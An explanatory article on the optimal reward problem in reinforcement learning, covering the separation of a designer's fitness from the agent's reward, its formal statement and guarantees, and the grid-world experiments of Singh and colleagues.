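# The optimal reward problem: choosing an agent's reward to serve its designer's objective

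## Reward as a score and reward as a signal to learn from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs which learn by acting. Such a program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future, without ever being shown the right action. The optimal reward problem is how to choose the reward so that the learner best serves its designer's purpose. From 2009 onwards, a group of researchers at the universities of Michigan and Massachusetts argued that the obvious choice, a reward that directly measures that purpose, is often not the best way to achieve it when the learner is limited in what it can compute, perceive or learn in time.

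### Agents, environments and states

The learner is an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment then produces the next observation, usually with some randomness. The sequence of observations and actions is the agent's history, and the number of steps over which it acts and learns is its lifetime. Sorg's doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), defines an agent as a mapping from the history so far to probabilities over actions, and an environment as a mapping from the history and the latest action to probabilities over the next observation.

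Histories grow with every step, so practical agents work from a state, which is a shorter summary of the history. If the summary keeps everything from the past that affects what can happen next, the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward. A chess position is very nearly a state of this kind because, apart from a few rules about castling and repetition, how the pieces got where they are doesn't matter.

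A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the state. The return is the reward the agent accumulates, and its task is to find a policy with a high expected return. Many agents discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ is a number below one. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

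An agent's observations often do not fully specify the state of its environment. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird perceives its own position and hunger, but it perceives a worm only when it stands on the same square. After it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Suppose the bird has just searched one of those two, found no worm, and returned to where the corridors begin. It observes exactly what it would have observed without the search, but its best next move is different because the worm cannot be in the corridor it has just left. Researchers call such an environment partially observable. The agent's history contains the missing information, which an agent with a suitable memory could use, but one that treats each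 observation as a complete state cannot use it, however long it lives.

### A learner that keeps a table and a learner that plans

Most of the early experiments on the optimal reward problem use one of two agents, and they respond to reward in different ways.

Q-learning works from a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state and an action. The entry is an estimate of the discounted return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. At the start the table holds guesses, commonly zeros. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it revises one entry:

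$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is a new estimate, the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action available in the new state. The learning rate α, which is 0.1 in Sorg's basic set-up, sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. The first meal therefore raises only the entry for the action that produced it. Later passes raise the entries for the actions before it, working back one step at a time.

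The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry in its current state. In a Markov decision process, the table converges to the true values in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. An agent with a lifetime of ten thousand steps may never get near those values, and its behavior in the meantime depends heavily on its initial guesses.

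Optimistic initialisation makes an agent explore by starting its value estimates too high. Suppose all the action values in the table start at zero, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, and a reward of −0.05 for each hungry step and 0.95 for a meal. An agent that stayed hungry forever would have a discounted return of −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5, so zero is far too high an estimate while meals are rare. The first action the agent tries in a state gives a temporal-difference error of −0.05, which lowers that action's entry to −0.005. The untried actions in that state are still at zero, so the agent picks one of them on its next visit. It tries every action this way in each state it reaches, without needing random exploration from ε. The effect fades as the entries fall towards their true values.

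If the reward is now 0 for a hungry step and 1 for a meal, no entry in the table changes until the agent finds food by chance. The entry for eating at that spot then rises to 0.1, higher than the entries around it, and the agent will find a better meal elsewhere only through random actions.

The second pair of rewards is the first pair with 0.05 added to each. Sorg gives the general rule that adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ), here 5, to every true value. This does not change the ranking of the policies. So two reward signals that rank policies identically can produce one agent that searches and another that settles for the first thing it finds.

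The planning agent that Singh, Lewis and colleagues use for the worm-hunting bird works differently. It learns a model of its environment by counting. If it has taken action a in state s on n(s, a) occasions, and n(s, a, s′) of those led to state s′, it puts the probability of that transition at

$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

It then calculates ahead in the model, starting from $Q_0 = 0$ and repeating

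$$Q_d(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')$$

After one round, each action's value is its immediate reward. The second round adds the reward from the best next step, and the rounds continue until the values barely change. The agent takes the action with the highest value, updates its counts, and repeats the calculation at the next step. One meal is enough to change the value of every square from which the model contains a route to the food, whereas Q-learning would need many visits to do the same.

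This planner takes random actions only to break ties. Until it has tried an action in a given state, its model predicts that the action will change nothing, so it has no incentive to explore. Optimistic starting values do not help, because repeated rounds of planning erase them. Subtracting 0.05 from every reward makes the Q-learning agent explore more thoroughly but does not change the planner's behavior. If the planner lacks exploration, a designer who wants to encourage it through the reward will have to do something other than lower every reward by the same amount.

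### One function for two purposes

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function is given as part of the problem and has two uses. The designer adds up the rewards to judge how well the agent did, and the agent learns from the same rewards as they arrive. Sorg starts from the idea that these uses can be separated. The designer can keep the same preferences but give the agent a different signal to learn from, chosen to produce the behaviour the designer most prefers.

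The fitness function is the designer's score for a whole history of the agent's behaviour, while the agent reward is the signal the agent learns or plans from. The term "fitness" comes from the first work on the problem, in which evolution was the designer.

Sorg illustrates the separation with chess. A designer wants a program that wins as many games as possible, and could reward it for a win and punish it for a loss. That feedback is sparse because it comes only at the end of a long game. A program that plans has to look many moves ahead to find any reward, and a program that learns has to work out which of its many moves led to the result. It might help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen. The designer doesn't care about capturing queens for its own sake, but adds this reward because it arrives sooner.

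Rewarding a chess program for capturing queens can also go wrong. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a captured queen 3. A program that takes the queen and then loses scores 2, more than it would for winning without the capture. If a queen is worth only 0.1, the same game scores −0.9. But pawns can promote, so a program could still run up a large total by letting its opponent make new queens and capturing them. The right value depends on the program as well as the rules of chess. A program that could search every line to the end of the game would need no reward for queens, while one that looks two moves ahead might need a large one. The designer has to find the value by trying different ones and counting the games won, which requires a score separate from the reward being tested.

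Even in ordinary practice, the signal an agent learns from can differ slightly from the score used to evaluate it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis stress that the discount factor is part of the agent and is not used to calculate fitness. In their experiment, fitness is the total amount of food eaten over a lifetime, with early and late meals counting equally, while the agent learns from discounted sums. Sorg observes that designers frequently train Q-learning agents on discounted reward but evaluate them on undiscounted reward, because Q-learning needs the discount to converge in many environments. The optimal reward problem also allows designers to give the agent a different reward function from the one they use to evaluate it.

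Designers may also not know their own preferences well enough to write them down, which is a separate and better known difficulty. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that drives on the shoulder of the road because nobody thought to penalise doing so. He sets this difficulty aside and assumes that the designer's objective is known and correct. The argument for giving the agent a different reward is therefore based on the agent's limits, not on mistakes in the objective.

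### Where rewards come from

Reinforcement learning theory places almost no conditions on the reward beyond a bound on its size. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, count this as a strength because the same algorithms can run with any reward, and as a weakness because it leaves open where rewards come from and what makes one better than another. Sorg credits their paper with first stating the optimal reward problem.

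In a forerunner to this work, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated organisms in an artificial world and gave them no external reward. Each organism inherited two small neural networks, one that picked actions and one that rated situations as good or bad. During the organism's life, a learning rule adjusted the first network using the second's ratings. Populations that combined learning with evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two.

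Singh and his co-authors distinguish their proposal from Ackley and Littman's using two terms from psychology. A primary reward is one whose effect evolution has wired in, such as the taste of food. A secondary reward is one that an animal has learned to associate with a primary reward, such as the sound of the cupboard where the food is kept. The entries in a Q-learning agent's table correspond to secondary rewards, because they are learned predictions of future reward. On Singh and his co-authors' reading, Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards directly and had no general theory of what a good reward is. In the 2009 scheme, evolution supplies only the primary reward, which has to work across all the environments that members of the species may be born into, and each agent learns the predictions that suit its own environment. Several other researchers had designed extra rewards for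 curiosity or for learning skills, but they started from an already fixed task reward, whereas Singh and his co-authors started with only the fitness function.

The change of view depends on where one puts the critic, the component that issues rewards. Textbook diagrams usually put it in the environment, outside the agent. But an animal's own brain generates its reward signal, for example in the dopamine system, and the same piece of food produces a different signal in a hungry rat than in a full one. The 2009 paper therefore redraws the diagram with a boundary between the whole organism and its external environment, so that all reward comes from within the organism. The organism contains the learning agent and an internal environment, which includes the critic and the systems that pass sensations to the agent and turn its decisions into movements.

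Evolution shaped the critic in animals, and there is good evidence that this critic does not simply measure reproductive success, or even bodily need. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review some of this evidence in the longer paper. Under certain conditions, hungry rats prefer exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and rats will cross a painful electrified grid to reach such a space. The appeal of exploring seems to be built in, rather than learned by associating exploration with finding food. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn the association. A secondary reward also loses its force unless the primary one keeps following it, but exploration does not lose its appeal in this way. Sorg adds an example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels: people still fear a snake after someone has assured them that it is harmless. People are poor at telling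 one kind of snake from another, and testing the assurance could kill them, so a general aversion to snakes can make up for this weakness.

An engineer who builds a robot has to supply its reward, as evolution did for animals. Sorg points out that the world rarely contains a critic that sends the robot the right reward, so designers build one, and it is as much a part of the machine as the sensors. Designers can choose among many things for it to measure. Barto and colleagues cite Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal, from the early 1990s, to reward an agent whenever its predictions of the world improve. Because the reward is for improvement rather than accuracy, the agent gains nothing by staying with what it can already predict. Even when a signal comes from outside, such as from a person pressing a button, someone has to decide that the machine will treat it as reward, and Sorg counts that decision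 as part of the design.

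## The formal statement and what it assumes

A designer who treats the reward as part of the machine needs a way to tell a good reward from a bad one. The 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues defines the best reward in words. In 2010, Singh and colleagues wrote the definition as an equation:

$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

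The formula is easiest to read from the right. F(h) is the fitness of h, the history of one lifetime. The angle brackets ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ denote the probability distribution over histories when agent A lives in environment E using reward r_A. Histories can vary because both the agent and the environment may behave randomly. The inner expectation averages fitness over that distribution, and the outer expectation averages the result over environments, weighted by their probabilities P. R_A is the reward space, the set of rewards the designer searches, and "arg max" picks the reward with the highest average.

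The reward affects the quantity the designer maximises only through the agent's behaviour. The total reward the agent collects does not appear in the equation. A reward of one million at every step and a reward of one thousandth at every step have the same value to the designer if they lead to the same behaviour.

A denotes the whole agent, including its learning algorithm, the form of its memory, and settings such as the learning rate and discount factor. The reward space has the subscript A because the agent must be able to compute its reward from features of its history. For example, a bird that cannot sense a worm from a distance cannot have a reward for getting closer to one.

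The definition places few other conditions on its parts. The agent must use the reward to guide its behaviour. Time must pass in steps in each environment, but the set of environments can be finite or infinite, and they need not be Markov decision processes. F can be any function that assigns a number to a lifetime's history.

The reward space must also contain the fitness-based reward, r_F, whose sum over a lifetime equals the fitness. If fitness is the number of offspring, r_F could be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. In principle every fitness function has such a reward, because a reward that may depend on the whole history can be 0 until the last step and then equal F(h). That reward would be hard to learn from because the feedback is sparse, as it is for a chess program that is told only whether it won or lost. Sorg notes that a designer may care about things the agent cannot observe,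 in which case the agent may be unable to compute r_F.

### Learning within a life and searching across lives

The equation contains two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the agent uses its reward to look for good behaviour during its life, in whichever environment it happens to be in. In the outer search, the designer looks for a good reward, judging each one by what happens over the lives of agents that use it.

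Singh and colleagues estimate the value of one reward by simulation. For a Q-learning agent with a given learning rate and exploration rate, they repeat these steps N times:

1. Draw an environment from P.
2. Reset the agent's table to its starting values.
3. Let the agent live a full lifetime in that environment, learning from the reward under test.
4. Compute the fitness of the resulting history.

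The estimate is the average of the N fitness values. They repeat the procedure over a coarse grid of learning rates and exploration rates, and score each reward by its best average. To find a good reward, they divide the range of possible reward values into a limited number of steps and try the combinations.

Because of the reset in step 2, nothing an agent learns in one life reaches the next. The reward stays the same, so it has to work in every environment. If food is in a different corner in each environment, a reward for going to the north-east corner would mislead most agents. A reward for eating is useful everywhere, and each agent can use its table to learn the way to the food. Singh and colleagues expect a good reward to reflect the agent's peculiarities too, because the agent is also the same in every environment.

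In this scheme the agent never needs to receive its fitness. Newer systems also keep fitness separate from the reward the agent learns from. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model writes candidate rewards and a reinforcement learning program trains on each one. The system uses measured task performance only to select among the rewards, and the learner does not observe it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares several such systems, credits the 2009 paper with the distinction between reward and fitness and restates the problem as

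$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here 𝒜_M(R) is the policy produced by training in environment M with reward R, and F scores that policy. The 2010 equation scores the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. An agent that needs 9,000 of its 10,000 steps to find a good policy has only 1,000 steps left to benefit from it, so its fitness is lower. The newer version is the special case in which F depends only on what happens after training ends.

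The optimal reward problem looks very similar to a family of problems called bilevel reinforcement learning. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) writes the outer objective as φ(x, θ*(x)), where x stands for the parameters of the reward and θ*(x) for a policy that is optimal under that reward. In the optimal reward problem, the agent may fall short of θ*(x) because it runs out of time, plans badly or settles for the first food it finds, and this affects its fitness. This difference is essential because an agent that always maximized its expected total reward over its lifetime would do no better with any other reward than with the fitness-based one.

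### One environment in place of many

Sorg states the problem for a single environment:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big]$$

G is the agent, M is its environment, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the history that results when the agent acts there with reward R. R_O is the fitness-based reward, which Sorg calls the objective reward. U combines the rewards of a lifetime into one number, so U with the subscript R_O serves as F. U may be a plain sum, a discounted sum or, for an infinite lifetime, the average reward per step.

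Sorg points out that his version is equivalent to the one with many environments, because one can imagine a coin toss at the beginning of time that settles which environment the agent is in. To see why, build a single environment M that first draws E from P, without showing the agent the result, and from then on behaves exactly like E. The probability of a history h in M is the sum, over all E, of P(E) times the probability of h in E. The expected fitness in M is therefore

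$$\sum_h F(h) \sum_E P(E)\,\Pr(h \mid A(r), E) \;=\; \sum_E P(E) \sum_h F(h)\,\Pr(h \mid A(r), E)$$

The right-hand side is the double average in the 2010 equation. Each reward has the same value in both versions, so the same rewards are optimal. Conversely, a single environment is a distribution that assigns probability 1 to that environment.

The combined environment is usually harder for the agent than any of its parts. Each part may be a Markov decision process, but the agent does not observe which one was drawn, so the whole is partially observable. Much of what the agent learns early in its life amounts to identifying its environment.

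Sorg notes a similar choice about where to specify the agent's lifetime. The designer can make it part of the objective by counting fitness only up to step 1,000, or leave the objective open-ended and have the environment move the agent after step 1,000 to a state where it stays forever and gains no fitness. The best reward is the same in both cases.

### Why the optimal reward never does worse

Let J(r) be the expected fitness of the agent when it uses reward r, which is the double average in the 2010 equation. The optimal reward r* has the highest J of any reward in the reward space, and the fitness-based reward r_F is in that space. Therefore

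$$J(r^{*}) \ge J(r_F)$$

The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works, and Sorg notes that it holds even when the agent and the designer add up rewards by different rules, for example when only the agent discounts. If the reward space is infinite, there may be no best reward, but the designer can still get as close as they like to the least upper bound on the attainable values. Adding rewards to the space can never lower that bound.

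The guarantee holds on average, not in every lifetime or environment. Suppose that, compared with the fitness-based reward, another reward raises fitness by 10 in nine environments out of ten and lowers it by 20 in the tenth. Average fitness rises by 7, but an agent in the tenth environment does worse. The guarantee also compares only rewards given to the same agent. A more capable agent using the fitness-based reward might do better than a limited one using its optimal reward.

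### A choice between near and far

A small example shows how the optimal reward depends on the agent, the environment and the lifetime. Suppose the agent lives for two steps and makes a single choice at the start. "Near" gives a fitness of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second. "Far" gives 0 on the first step, then 3 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p. Here p can be the share of environments in which "far" always gives 0, or the chance that it gives 0 within a single environment. The expected fitness of "near" is 1, and that of "far" is 3(1 − p).

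A planner that looks one step ahead picks the action with the higher immediate reward. Under the fitness-based reward, it chooses "near", which gives 1, over "far", which gives 0. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for choosing "far", the planner chooses "far" instead, for an expected fitness of 3(1 − p). The bonus itself doesn't count toward fitness, so it helps only when 3(1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p is below 2/3. The bonus raises expected fitness from 1 to 2.4 if p is 0.2, but lowers it to 0.3 if p is 0.9, in which case the fitness-based reward is better.

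A planner that looks two steps ahead, with a correct model and no discounting, compares 1 with 3(1 − p). It makes the better choice at every value of p, so it needs no bonus. If its model wrongly gave the 3 a probability of 1, the planner would always take "far". The designer could correct this by subtracting 3p from the reward for "far", which brings the planner's total to the true value of 3(1 − p).

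Now suppose the agent lives for only one step. "Near" still gives a reward of 1, but "far" gives nothing because the agent dies before receiving the 3. The one-step planner correctly chooses "near". If p is below 2/3, the two-step planner chooses "far" and gets nothing, because it counts a reward that would come after the agent's death. It needs a corrected reward, such as a penalty of 3 for choosing "far", which makes its total for that choice −3p. The table gives the results for p = 0.2.

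| Planner | Lifetime | Choice and expected fitness with the fitness-based reward | An optimal reward | Choice and expected fitness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Two steps | Near, 1 | Add 2 for "far" | Far, 2.4 |
| Two steps ahead | Two steps | Far, 2.4 | Fitness-based | Far, 2.4 |
| One step ahead | One step | Near, 1 | Fitness-based | Near, 1 |
| Two steps ahead | One step | Far, 0 | Subtract 3 for "far" | Near, 1 |

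The two-step planner is the more powerful of the two, but it is the one that needs a reward different from the designer's objective when the agent's lifetime is short. Whether an agent needs such a reward depends on how well its planning method suits its lifetime.

The result also depends on which rewards the designer can choose from. Suppose the agent could observe, before choosing, whether the 3 is present. The designer could then give the one-step planner the bonus for "far" only when it is. The planner would collect 3 in a fraction 1 − p of its lives and 1 in the rest, averaging 3 − 2p. At p = 0.5 that is 2, compared with 1.5 for the unconditional bonus and 1 for no bonus. A search could find this better reward only if the reward space included rewards that depend on whether the 3 is present.

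### Tied rewards and noisy estimates

The one-step planner in the example behaves the same with any bonus above 1. Ties like this are common because many rewards produce identical behaviour. For example, the worm-hunting planning agent of Singh and colleagues behaves the same if the designer multiplies all its rewards by a positive number. They used this to shorten their search over rewards. Their reward had two adjustable weights, and they needed to vary only the weights' signs and relative sizes, plus try the case in which both are zero.

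How many rewards tie depends on the agent. For example, adding a constant to every reward matters to a Q-learning agent but not to that planner. Doubling every reward makes no difference to a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero, since every entry doubles as well. Because of these ties, r* is usually one member of a set of optimal rewards, which is why *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes its equation with "∈" instead of "=". The exact numbers in a reward found by a search are therefore partly arbitrary, and differences between rewards matter only if they change the agent's behaviour.

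Simulation gives the designer only an estimate of J(r). If fitness varies from life to life with standard deviation σ, an average over N independent lives has a standard error of σ/√N. With p = 0.6 in the near/far example, the bonus raises expected fitness from 1 to 1.2. Each life's fitness is then either 3 or 0, so the standard deviation is about 1.5, and an average over 100 lives has a standard error of about 0.15. About one time in eleven, the estimate would fall below 1 and the designer would wrongly reject the bonus. With a thousand lives, this mistake would almost never happen.

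Picking the highest of many estimates creates a further bias. Suppose a thousand rewards all have a true expected fitness of 100, and the errors in their estimates are independent and roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 106.5, so a designer who compared it with 100 would report a gain that doesn't exist.

This weakens the guarantee, though it doesn't remove it. Write Ĵ for the estimates and r̂ for the reward with the highest estimate. If every estimate is within δ of the truth, then

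$$J(\hat r) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat r) - \delta \;\ge\; \hat J(r^{*}) - \delta \;\ge\; J(r^{*}) - 2\delta$$

The search can therefore pick a reward that is worse than the fitness-based reward, but by no more than 2δ. This bound holds only if the designer also tried the fitness-based reward. If the search covers only part of the reward space, r* in this inequality is the best reward in that part.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows how much the estimates can change. The researchers tuned twelve parameters of an intrinsic reward, once by random sampling and once with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that keeps shifting its samples towards the candidates that have scored best. When they evaluated the finalists again, every CMA-ES finalist scored lower than before and every random-search finalist scored higher. Selecting on noise would explain the falls but not the rises, and the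 researchers call the pattern exploratory. Whatever the cause, a finalist's first score did not predict its second well. The usual remedy is to run the finalists and the fitness-based reward again in fresh environments and compare only the new scores.

Singh and colleagues accept that their search is approximate and write the reward it finds as r̂*. They say that none of their arguments depends on finding the true optimum, because they are interested in rewards that do better than others. Checking that one reward does better than another is much easier than checking that it is optimal. In their 2009 paper, they compared rewards with paired t tests, which use the differences between matched runs to cancel out whatever the runs share. All the differences they report were significant at p < 10⁻⁵.

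### The assumptions

The equation assumes that the fitness function is known and correct. If F leaves out something the designer cares about, searching more effectively for a reward that maximises F can lead to behaviour the designer likes less. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies reached more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own score, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. The study was small, but the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these reached comparable scores. Because no learning was involved, this suggests a fault in the score itself. By the definition of the optimal reward, any reward that produced such behaviour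 would count as a success.

The formal statement also assumes that only the average of F counts. Sorg bases this on decision theory, which shows that under mild conditions a numerical score over histories can represent a designer's preferences. A designer who dislikes risk can often express that through F. In the near/far example with p = 0.6, "far" has the higher average, but six lives in ten yield no food. If a life without food is a disaster, the designer can set F to 1 for a life that yields any food and 0 otherwise. "Near" then scores 1 and "far" 0.4, so the bonus is a mistake. Some aims do not fit this form. For example, a designer who wants the best possible result in the worst environment is not maximising the average of any F, and needs a different equation.

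The average also depends on P. The simulation procedure draws from a set of environments that may not resemble the ones the agent will meet. A designer who believes that p is 0.2 when it is 0.9 will give the one-step planner the bonus and leave it with 0.3 instead of 1. The never-worse guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it holds only for the distribution the designer used.

The agent, too, is fixed before the search begins. In the near/far example, a designer with enough computing power could replace the one-step planner with a two-step planner and forget about the bonus. Sorg writes down the joint problem, in which the designer chooses both the reward and everything else about the agent:

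$$(R^{*}, \theta^{*}) = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R},\; \theta \in \Theta} \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R,\theta)\rangle\,\big]$$

Θ is the set of agents that the designer is willing and able to build. Sorg does not generally solve the joint problem of choosing a reward and an agent from Θ in his experiments, although he suggests that it may sometimes be easier than choosing either alone. The simulation procedure of Singh and colleagues does a small part of this, since it tunes the learning rate and the exploration rate separately for each reward. A designer who later changes the agent should repeat the search for a reward, because a reward that corrects for one agent's weakness can harm an agent that doesn't have that weakness.

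Finally, the equation leaves out the computation needed to search for a reward and to compute that reward while the agent is running. Time spent testing rewards could instead go into deeper planning. Sorg shows how much computation the reward itself can require. If the designer already knows which action is best in every state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other will make even a one-step planner behave perfectly. But that reward already contains the solution, so finding it was as hard as solving the original problem. Optimal rewards are useful in practice because designers search small spaces of simple rewards and leave the rest of the problem to the agent.

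### Teams of agents

*Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extends the problem to several agents that work together without communicating. Each agent has its own reward, and the designer judges the rewards together by one shared objective, computed from the team's history. The never-worse guarantee still holds if each agent's reward space contains the shared objective.

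In one of the two test environments, a pair of agents has to collect food and repair a shelter that breaks with probability 0.3 at each step. With the same computing time per decision, agents that learned separate rewards did best. Agents that shared one learned reward did slightly worse, and agents that planned directly on the shared objective did far worse. When the rewards were separate, one agent usually got a small bonus for visiting places it had not been to recently, which suits a food gatherer, and the other got a small penalty for the same thing, which kept it near the shelter.

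In the second environment, where two agents have to trap a prey in a corner, learning one shared reward worked better than learning a separate reward for each agent. The best pair of separate rewards can't be worse than the best shared reward, because the designer can give both agents the same one. Sharing did better because it made the search easier, since the learning algorithm had to adjust only one number instead of two that interact.

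## Food, water and boxes: rewards found for a population of grid worlds

Singh and colleagues first applied their definition in 2009, in two simulated worlds where a single reward had to serve agents placed in different environments. Both worlds use the same 6 by 6 grid, which walls divide into four 3 by 3 rooms, with gaps for the agent to pass through. The agent can try to move north, south, east or west, but sometimes a move fails and it stays where it was. It learns by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.99, and every entry in its table starts at a random value between −0.001 and 0.001, which is effectively zero.

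In each world, the researchers compare the best reward they found with two versions of the fitness-based reward. The simple version gives a positive number for an event that raises fitness and zero for everything else. In the general version, the designer chooses both numbers, so an ordinary step can carry a small negative reward.

### Hungry-Thirsty

In the first world, Hungry-Thirsty, one corner of the grid always has food and another always has water. The two corners are chosen at random before each life, from twelve possible arrangements, and stay the same until the life ends. The agent has two extra actions, eat and drink, which work only in the right corner. Eating makes it not hungry for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after about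 ten steps on average, so an agent that stays by the food soon stops gaining fitness.

The agent's state consists of its position, its hunger and its thirst. That makes 144 states and, with six actions, 864 entries in the table. The reward can depend only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1, with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best reward they found was:

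| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry at nearly every step, so the top row has the most influence on what it does between meals. The two values in that row differ by 0.04, which is the thirst penalty. For each penalty, the researchers plotted the highest fitness that any reward with that penalty achieved. Fitness peaked at 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around the peak beat the best fitness-based reward, which ignores thirst and so has a penalty of zero.

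Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. A search over thousands of rewards will always turn up some lucky estimates, but if luck explained this result, some of these rewards should have favoured being thirsty.

An agent rewarded only for eating would eventually learn to drink as well, because Q-learning passes value back from a meal to the actions that led to it, but it would learn slowly. To eat, the agent has to drink and then reach the food before it gets thirsty again. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, put the distance between two corners at 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps, depending on the walls between them. Even if the agent walked straight from the water to food 10 steps away, it would still be able to eat on arrival only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the time. An agent that doesn't know where the food is and wanders will succeed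 much less often. Once the agent does eat, Q-learning still has to pass the value of the meal back along the route to the drink, and then to the squares the agent crosses on its way to the water. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward at once, so it can learn the way to the water before it has ever eaten.

If the penalty is too large, the agent drinks at the expense of eating. In a simplified example, a round trip to the food brings two meals, each worth 0.5 more than an ordinary hungry step, and the agent is thirsty for ten steps of the trip. If it stayed at the water and kept drinking, it would almost never be thirsty. Ignoring the discount, the trip is therefore worth 1 minus ten times the thirst penalty, compared with staying. The agent gains 0.6 by going if the penalty is 0.04, but loses 1 if the penalty is 0.2. With the larger penalty, an agent that has learned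 to maximise its reward perfectly will stay at the water and never eat. Singh and colleagues found rewards that kept the agent free of thirst far more often than the best reward did, but under those rewards it ate too rarely to gain much fitness.

The slightly negative reward for being hungry but not thirsty also matters, because it keeps the agent exploring. Standing at the water forever would give a discounted return of −1, which is below the starting value of the actions the agent hasn't tried. If the reward were 0.01 instead, the return would be 1, and an agent that hadn't yet found the food would have little reason to leave.

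The four values are the best only among the combinations the researchers tried. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for reward functions in the same world using genetic programming, which breeds small programs and keeps the ones that score best. His programs could compute any number from the agent's hunger and thirst instead of picking from a fixed list. The best of them gave higher fitness than the 2009 reward. Researchers have since used Hungry-Thirsty to test how well experts choose rewards by hand.

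### Boxes

The second world, Boxes, replaces the food and water with two boxes in randomly chosen corners, which gives six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escapes. The agent must therefore find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and satisfies the agent for one step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent can observe the state of both boxes from anywhere in the grid.

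Singh and colleagues ran the experiment under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so the agent cannot gain fitness in the first half of its life, whatever reward it is given. They compare this period to a childhood in which an animal can play but does not yet benefit from it.

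The reward can depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on its position. The researchers tried 54,000 such rewards. In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues give the values of the best ones:

| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
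| Satisfied, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward is −0.05 for almost every hungry step and −0.01 for a step on which a box is half-open. Opening a box therefore improves the agent's reward by 0.04 for one step, whether or not there is food inside. During the foodless half of its life, the agent learns where the boxes are, how to walk between them and how to open them. Under the fitness-based reward, it receives −0.01 whatever it does in that half, so it has no reason to prefer opening a box to any other action.

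Once the boxes fill at step 10,000, an agent with the best reward gains fitness at a nearly constant rate, because it is already opening boxes and only has to learn to eat. An agent with the best fitness-based reward gains fitness slowly at first and then faster, as it learns that opening boxes leads to food. The incentive to open boxes is useful only if it lasts for those 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues point out that a bonus whose influence fades with learning, as it does in potential-based shaping, might be gone before the food arrives.

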